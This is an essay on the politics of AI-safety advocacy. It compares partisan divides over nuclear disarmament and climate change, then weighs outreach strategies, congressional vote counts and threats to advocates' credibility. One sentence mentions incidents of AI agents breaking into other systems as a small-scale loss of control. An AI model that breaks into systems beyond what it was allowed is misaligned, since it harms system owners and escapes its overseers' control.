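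A pressure group opposed to CND paid for that poll, and the question mentioned the Soviet Union. In a poll for CND a month earlier, Gallup had asked about a defence policy "based on the possible use of nuclear weapons", which 46% opposed and 40% favoured. In *Bruce's Tribe*, a blog post for a peace campaigners' newspaper, Rai finds that support for unilateral disarmament ranged from 15% to 59% across 24 polls from 1954 to 2015, depending partly on the wording.

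Labour's adoption of unilateral disarmament seems to have hurt both the party and the policy. Survey evidence from the 1983 election suggests that it lost Labour many votes, and that the party might have limited the damage by stressing Britain's lack of control over American cruise missiles on its soil. Labour dropped the policy in 1989. By 2015 it officially supported renewing Britain's nuclear-armed submarines, although Clements cites a poll in which three-quarters of its parliamentary candidates disagreed. The cruise missiles did leave Britain, but under a treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987.

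### Checking the candidate causes

Cues from politicians explain the American divide over climate well, but they explain opinion on the nuclear freeze less well. Reagan attacked the freeze repeatedly in 1982, yet average support was almost the same in 1983. Republican support may have fallen while Democratic support rose, but high overall support limited how far the parties could diverge. Two years may also be too short for cues to divide opinion as they did on climate over two decades. In Britain, cues may have widened an existing gap.

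The explanation that an industry has much to lose fits climate change better than nuclear weapons. In the 25-country survey, right-wing views were more strongly linked to climate scepticism in countries with higher carbon emissions per person, which the researchers treat as a rough measure of how much people and companies there stand to lose. With only 25 countries, something else associated with high emissions could explain the pattern.

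Ozone depletion is a useful comparison because its remedy also restricted business. American scientists warned in 1976 that chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators were destroying the ozone layer. Some companies and officials disputed the evidence, but no popular movement of ozone sceptics followed, and the Senate unanimously approved a treaty to restrict the chemicals. Manufacturers were already developing substitutes, so they had less reason to oppose the treaty. Nuclear weapons contractors stood to lose a good deal in both Britain and the United States, so their interests do not explain why the freeze and CND fared so differently.

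How closely the remedy matched one party's programme best explains that difference. Republicans could support a mutual freeze without trusting Moscow or weakening the United States, while Conservatives who supported unilateral disarmament would have had to accept exactly what their party warned against. Labour was also campaigning on defence, an issue on which British voters tended to trust the Conservatives more. The choice of policy tool was likewise one of the four triggers of partisanship in American state legislatures. But the remedy explains less about climate change, because cutting emissions requires government intervention in Germany and Britain too, and scepticism there was almost unrelated to whether people were on the left or the right.

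The party system affects who adopts a cause. In several western European countries, new environmentalist parties took up nuclear disarmament, whereas in Britain the issue divided the two largest parties. British voters rarely elect small parties, so activists had good reason to try to win over Labour. Once they succeeded, the party's manifesto committed every Labour candidate to disarmament, while in the United States individual Republicans could vote for the nuclear freeze. However, a system dominated by two parties does not make division inevitable. Britain had such a system for most of the period in which climate change became a political issue, and its main parties did not divide over it.

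No single cause explains every case. In the United States, action on climate change threatened an industry, conservatives disliked the proposed remedy, and voters had heard years of cues on the issue from Democrats. The president opposed the nuclear freeze, but its remedy appealed to voters in both parties.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

In the United States, the political divide over climate change grew over about two decades as Republicans became more sceptical, whereas the divide over the risk of extinction from AI opened within three years, mostly because liberals became more worried.

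Some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from the companies building it. Some of their executives signed a statement calling AI an extinction risk, while oil executives signed no such statement about oil. Warnings from inside the industry make the danger harder to dismiss as an invention of people hostile to business, but voters who distrust the companies have a reason to distrust the warnings too. AI companies and their leaders have also funded both sides of the argument over regulation.

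The risk of human extinction from AI has no equivalent of Hiroshima or a century of temperature records. Incidents in which AI agents break into other systems show a loss of control on a small scale, but people must still judge the larger danger mainly from what others tell them. Cues from political parties could therefore affect opinion more than they do on nuclear weapons or climate change.

The remedies for AI risk resemble those for both nuclear weapons and climate change. A treaty that also binds China answers the objection that an American pause would help a rival, much as a mutual nuclear freeze did. Licensing companies at home looks more like climate regulation. Nuclear arsenals belonged to governments, which could agree to cut them and count one another's missiles. But private companies own most advanced AI systems, and software is easier to copy and hide than missiles. An AI treaty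 would therefore need domestic rules to enforce it, so its supporters could not entirely avoid the argument over regulation.

The American parties were also more mixed in the early 1980s, with more liberals among Republicans, such as Hatfield, and more hawks among Democrats, such as Jackson. A campaign seeking Republican sponsors for an AI treaty in 2026 has far fewer moderates to approach, but it can also turn to populists such as Josh Hawley, who distrust AI companies for their own reasons.

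## Competing strategies for outreach and their cost in credibility

Advocates have proposed five ways to win political support or avoid losing it: staying silent on every other issue, accepting alignment with the left, bargaining with the tech right, allying with populists on both sides, or using different messengers for each side. The case for each rests mostly on predictions about how politicians and voters will react, which researchers have only partly tested.

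### The votes a safety bill needs

Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate that convenes on 3 January 2027, including two independents who sit with them (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). Most bills will still need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, in which senators block a bill by refusing to end debate. President Trump can also veto bills until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 of the 435 representatives if everyone votes (Mesa, 2026, *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*). Democrats had won 260 House seats by 4 December, with two races undecided (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*).

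Suppose every Democrat supports a bill that requires companies to test their most powerful AI systems. The table shows what happens as more Republicans join them, assuming Republicans win both undecided House seats.

| Republicans who join | Senate votes | House votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 260 | Blocked in the Senate |
| 10% (4 senators, 17 representatives) | 60 | 277 | Passes, but cannot survive a veto |
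| 20% (8 senators, 35 representatives) | 64 | 295 | Passes, but the Senate cannot override a veto |
| 25% (11 senators, 43 representatives) | 67 | 303 | Becomes law even if Trump vetoes it |

A bill that only Republicans supported would have 44 votes in the Senate and need 16 Democrats to pass. Democrats may not be united either, since several in Congress opposed California's SB 1047. If six Democratic senators voted against the testing bill, it would need ten Republican votes to pass and 17, or 39% of Senate Republicans, to override a veto.

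Trump's signature therefore lowers the number of Republican senators a bill needs by at least seven, and probably by more, because some Republicans would vote for a bill only if he supported it. Abolishing the filibuster would not change this. Democrats could abolish it with 51 votes, but four members of their caucus publicly oppose the idea, according to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026). Even if they succeeded, the president could veto whatever they passed. Mesa also describes a plan by a Democratic and a Republican senator to let bipartisan bills pass with a simple majority, but adopting it would take 67 votes.

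### Silence on other issues

Some advocates want the movement to speak only about the policies its cause requires, such as licensing, chip controls and treaties. They argue that advocates who also comment on immigration or housing would lead listeners to wonder how seriously they take the risk, as people would wonder about an astronomer who warned of an approaching asteroid and then turned to arguing about zoning.

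This advice assumes that voicing unrelated opinions reduces trust in the movement among people who disagree with them, and that avoiding such opinions helps keep the movement from being associated with a party. *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden measurably reduced trust in the journal among Trump supporters, which supports the first assumption. But an endorsement by a famous journal is a much stronger signal than a researcher's post about housing, and no published experiment appears to have tested the effect of such posts.

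The second assumption seems weaker. Cues from politicians explain the American divide on climate change better than activists' views on other subjects do. Trump called Anthropic "radical left" during a dispute over military contracts, and silence about housing would not have prevented that. Defenders of the rule reply that because opponents will attack anyway, advocates should not give them extra material. That is reasonable, since advocates lose little by staying silent, but it makes the rule a precaution rather than a complete strategy.

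The rule is also harder to apply than it sounds, because advocates who agree to avoid unrelated issues can still disagree about which issues are unrelated. An advocate who expects AI to lead first to dictatorship, and only later to extinction, would consider surveillance and the concentration of wealth part of the cause. One who fears a sudden loss of control might consider both distractions.

### A home on the left

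The forum writer titotal argued in early 2025 that effective altruists have little say in whether AI becomes a partisan issue. In titotal's view, the industry had already sided with the right, so opposition would settle on the left, where people distrust big business and favour regulation. If advocates refused to join that opposition, titotal argued, a left-wing movement against AI would go ahead without them.

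Some later events fit this prediction. Liberals became much more worried about extinction while conservatives did not, and Democrats in more than 130 races in 2026 attacked technology companies or data centres. But the argument also requires the right to be closed to the cause, and the evidence for that is weak. In September 2026, 44% of conservatives were still concerned that AI would end humanity. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes objections to AI across the political spectrum, over copyright, children, unemployment and theology. Schneier, in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, argues that both parties have strong reasons to support state AI laws, and quotes Senator Marsha Blackburn's warning that a moratorium would let big technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Blackburn is a Republican willing to restrict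 the industry, although her warning does not mention extinction.

The left may not want the advocates either. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes a former Biden official as saying that people on the left in Washington think effective altruists "are the devil". Many on the left also doubt that AI works well enough to be very dangerous. Supporters of the strategy can point to Bernie Sanders, who met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in February 2026 and takes the risk of extinction seriously. They can also argue that a sceptic who thinks AI is mostly hype may still vote to restrain the companies. That argument applies to rules on today's products, but someone who does not expect superintelligence has little reason to make sacrifices for a treaty against it.

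Advocates could also accept titotal's premise and draw the opposite conclusion. If the left will oppose the industry whatever advocates do, their time is better spent on conservatives. A bill will need Republican support until 2029, when a Democratic president could sign one passed by Democrats alone, provided they had abolished the filibuster. Advocates who expect dangerous systems before then cannot wait that long.

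### A bargain with the tech right

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, drafted a federal law that would give both safety advocates and the industry something they want. *Be It Enacted*, published in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, would require companies that spend heavily on AI research to publish how they test for severe risks and reduce them. Companies with widely used models would have to publish how they intend the models to behave. In return, states could not enact AI-specific laws on pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health for three years, though the companies' duties would be permanent. General laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, would still apply.

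The commentator Anton Leicht endorsed the trade in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*. Leicht thinks the alliance against pre-emption is misleadingly broad. Unions and child safety groups agree that a ten-year ban on state laws is a bad idea, but a group worried about jobs has no particular reason to support a bill about the most advanced systems.

In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht predicts that the tech right will lose influence as the public pays more attention to AI, because it offers the president expertise, money and business ties but few voters. Leicht expects populists to replace it, and expects them to understand the technology less well and care less about technical safety. While the tech right remains, Republicans stay divided, which gives outsiders room to make deals. Leicht also suggests that David Sacks attacks safety advocates because no Republican senator belongs to their movement,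 which makes them a safe target, whereas attacking people who worry about jobs or children would start a fight inside the party.

If the tech right is getting weaker, advocates could wait for better terms. Leicht acknowledges in *The Night Before Preemption* that safety advocates believe time is on their side, but replies that public attention mostly strengthens groups concerned with other harms. A later law could therefore be stricter overall but contain less about catastrophe.

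A draft bill partly tested the two views in June 2026. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed combining federal rules for the most advanced AI with a three-year pre-emption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group said the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". Leicht reports in *The Flood* that it would have made the strictest state rules national and easier to enforce, but prominent safety groups still rejected it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is linked to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht liked the draft but concedes that it would probably have failed anyway.

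The groups that refused have so far gained from waiting. In 2025, Republicans needed about seven Democratic senators to pass pre-emption through the normal procedure, as LawAI, a legal research institute, pointed out. From January the Democrats will control both chambers, so the industry will need their agreement for any pre-emption. But the Democrats will still need Trump's signature or 11 Republican senators, and pre-emption is one of the few things they could offer that the White House is known to want.

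Supporters of the bargain tend to overlook a moral problem with it. Advocates would get rules on catastrophic risk by giving up state laws on discrimination and mental health, which matter more to other people than to them. Civil rights and child safety groups would have good reason not to trust the advocates again.

### An alliance of populists

Alex McCoy, who runs outreach to the left at the campaign group Humans First, believes persuasion alone will never match the industry's money. McCoy told Transformer that advocates must join with groups that have their own power, such as people angry about jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centres. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, is mainly worried about extinction but thinks "we have to take side roads to get to the destination".

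The premise is that anger about present harms can produce laws that also reduce the risk of extinction. There is good evidence of that anger. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state laws, and voters restricted data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots in November 2026. In Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer, an opponent of the alliance, complains that a populist movement now threatens the tech right's plans to build more computing capacity. By contrast, a March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the race to build advanced AI drew at most a couple of hundred people.

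There is much less evidence that this anger helps reduce extinction risk. Blocking a ban on state AI laws preserved California's and New York's safety laws, but people only need to dislike a bill to block it. Sanders and Steve Bannon's disagreement over China suggests the alliance would struggle to agree on a treaty.

Leicht mainly fears that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns about AI would drop extinction, which only a few of its members put first. Supporters reply that the issue has little public support to lose. Transformer cites a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll in which extinction ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. McCoy adds that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that advocates who stay out will see their concerns "left out".

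### Separate messengers

*The Flood* recommends something closer to a collection of small movements. Leicht argues that a bill can reach 60 votes in the Senate only if every politician can explain it to their own voters, and that a single network cannot supply all the explanations. A candidate on the right may want to hear from a donor who cares about AI safety, but not if the donor has roots in the Democratic establishment. A pro-technology moderate would avoid the usual regulation groups, while a left-wing populist would avoid anyone with ties to AI companies.

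These examples reflect Leicht's judgement, and researchers have tested little of it. Conservatives in Engagious' focus groups were unconvinced when a script cited the heads of AI companies, but those groups were not a controlled experiment. Public First already has one arm for each party, but the national swing to the Democrats makes its November results poor evidence about which messengers are effective.

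Those who prefer a single well-funded network think it could concentrate on the few decisions that matter. They expect Democrats to lead on regulation, and doubt that any Democrat can win against unions and child safety groups. Leicht answers that money does little once a race becomes a contest between rival AI committees. In the Manhattan primary, the safety network outspent the industry, but its candidate still lost. Leicht also says such fights have led congressional leaders to advise members to avoid the subject. Safety groups that disagree with one another might cause less backlash, because opponents would find it harder to campaign against them as a bloc.

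The drawback is that the groups would sometimes oppose one another's bills. Leicht accepts this and thinks competition would improve the proposals. Competition could also give undecided politicians an excuse to do nothing until the experts agree.

### Which harms to lead with

Disagreements over allies often turn into disagreements over which message to lead with. In experiments, messages about jobs, children and other familiar harms have mostly worked best for getting the public to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues found that extinction messages had the least potential to mobilise people. In a randomised trial in March 2026, the Social Change Lab, a British research group, had 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. These scores are relative, not percentages of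 people who would act.

Campaigns have other aims, though. ControlAI leads with the risk of extinction, and more than 125 British lawmakers have signed its statement. Signing is easy, and a lawmaker has time to question a campaigner in a meeting, so this result is compatible with the earlier one. A group that wants thousands of people at a town meeting might sensibly open with electricity bills, but a group that wants a minister to consider a treaty has to explain what the treaty would prevent.

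Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines did not reliably distract readers from present harms. The opposite fear, that broader appeals crowd out extinction risk, is about the contents of laws more than readers' attention. Nobody has measured this effect across many bills, but there are individual cases on both sides.

The advertisements against Trahan are the best example in its favour. According to Leicht, they linked pre-emption to civil rights violations and school shootings but did not discuss whether the draft would make advanced AI safer. A voter could have watched them without learning that AI safety advocates were involved or what those advocates wanted.

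Legislators still addressed severe risk in New York, where the RAISE Act passed while a broader bill against discrimination died, and in the European Union, where the much wider AI Act brought loss of control into regulation. In both cases, specialists wrote provisions on severe risk into the text and defended them. Advocates therefore seem able to keep other issues from crowding out severe risk when they take part in drafting, but a popular campaign that leaves the drafting to others could easily see the subject dropped.

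Campaigning on a familiar harm can also lead to the wrong remedy. A local ban on a data centre satisfies residents who object to its noise and water use, but the developer may then build it in the next state. A rule requiring companies to test models before release could protect both children and the wider public. Advocates who care about extinction gain more from campaigning for such a rule, even if a campaign against a data centre attracts more people.

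### What costs advocates credibility

Company money is the most obvious liability, because Anthropic funds Public First Action and two of the movement's largest donors were early investors in Anthropic. Leicht expects the problem to grow as AI companies go public and their employees become rich enough to fund politics on a large scale. If that money passes through a few organisations, opponents can easily present the whole cause as one company's project.

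Some people inside the movement see why outsiders are suspicious. In a survey described by Transformer, 17 prominent AI safety experts named the community's mistakes, including insularity and overly theoretical arguments. One of them, the researcher Daniel Filan, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think something was going wrong. Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, noted that outsiders find it hard to trust stated motives that lead to the same results as "deliberate power-seeking".

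These arguments are about trust, but no published experiment appears to have measured how AI company funding affects trust in an advocacy group. In a simple test, researchers could show everyone the same message about a testing law, tell a random half that its sponsor had received money from Anthropic, and compare the two groups' trust in the sponsor by political party. Without such a test, advocates can only guess whether the trust they gained by refusing the money would outweigh the campaigning they could no longer fund.

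Partisan staff can damage credibility in a similar way. Critics have often pointed to the former Biden officials who went to work with Anthropic, but in 2026 the company's reputation was almost the same among Republicans and Democrats. Most voters probably never learn who works for such organisations, but politicians and their aides do, so the damage may occur mainly in private meetings, which polls don't measure. Hiring Republicans would help in those meetings, though less if all the group's donations had gone to Democrats.

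Groups that tailor their messages risk looking opportunistic, and Leicht warns in *Threading the Needle* that transparent opportunism can hurt AI policy with both parties. Leicht also wants the case for safety available "in all languages", and whether that is compatible with the warning depends on what changes between audiences. A group can tell conservatives that a testing law protects power stations and tell progressives that it protects patients, because both can be true. But if it tells conservatives that the law will help America win the race with China and tells progressives that the law will end the race, it has misled at least one of them. Lawmakers from the two parties sit on the same committees, so they are likely to find out.

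Using different messengers for different audiences reduces the risk to credibility only if the messengers believe what they say. A Christian conservative who opposes superintelligence on religious grounds is sincere when making that case to a church. If a secular consultant uses the same religious language without believing it, journalists can find out who paid for the message.

Violent language can damage a cause much faster. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman just over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the right response to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman regretted the wording and said he had meant that the public would want the work shut down. In April 2026, after someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home, reporters found that the man arrested had posted in an online forum run by the campaign group PauseAI, which condemned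 the attack. A group cannot control everyone who hears its warning, but it can choose its spokespeople carefully and offer frightened listeners lawful ways to act.

### Advice for Britain and multi-party systems

Staying silent on other issues makes sense for advocacy groups almost anywhere, and it may matter more in Britain than in the United States. Most British supporters of binding rules come from parties that disagree about nearly everything else, and voters don't yet associate the subject with any one party. If a group also campaigned on immigration, for example, some of its signatories would have to leave.

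The case for aligning with the left is different in Britain because Labour has a large majority in the Commons. The government could pass an AI law without any Conservative votes, and no president could veto it. British advocates therefore need the support of ministers more than they need votes from several parties. But the next government could repeal the law just as easily, so Conservative and Reform UK support matters for keeping it. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, for example, won over Labour, but its policy did not outlast the party's election defeats.

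Ball's bargain does not transfer well to Britain or the EU, because it depends on a conflict between American states and the federal government. Westminster can already override AI laws made elsewhere in Britain, and the AI Act applies across the EU. The nearest European equivalent would be to accept delays or lighter duties for ordinary uses of AI in exchange for stricter rules on the most powerful models. Politicians on the right who thought the Digital Omnibus cut too little might consider this, but the Greens and The Left would probably object for the same reason as American civil rights groups.

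Allying with populists is riskier where other parties refuse to govern with the far right, as they do with Alternative for Germany (AfD). An American campaigner can seek votes from both Hawley and Sanders because the two senators need not form a government together. In Germany, a campaign that openly allied with the AfD could lose the support of several larger parties and gain only that of a party with no ministers. It is safer to look first for supporters in the parties likely to form the next coalition, without attacking the others.

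Separate messengers suit multi-party systems in principle, because a country with five parties needs more than a left-wing and a right-wing version of the case. Axel Voss can present inspections to fellow conservatives as a way to bind American and Chinese companies, while Sergey Lagodinsky can present a treaty to Greens as restraint. Both politicians already hold these views, so nobody has to invent a message for them. But smaller countries may not have enough advocates to staff a group for every party.
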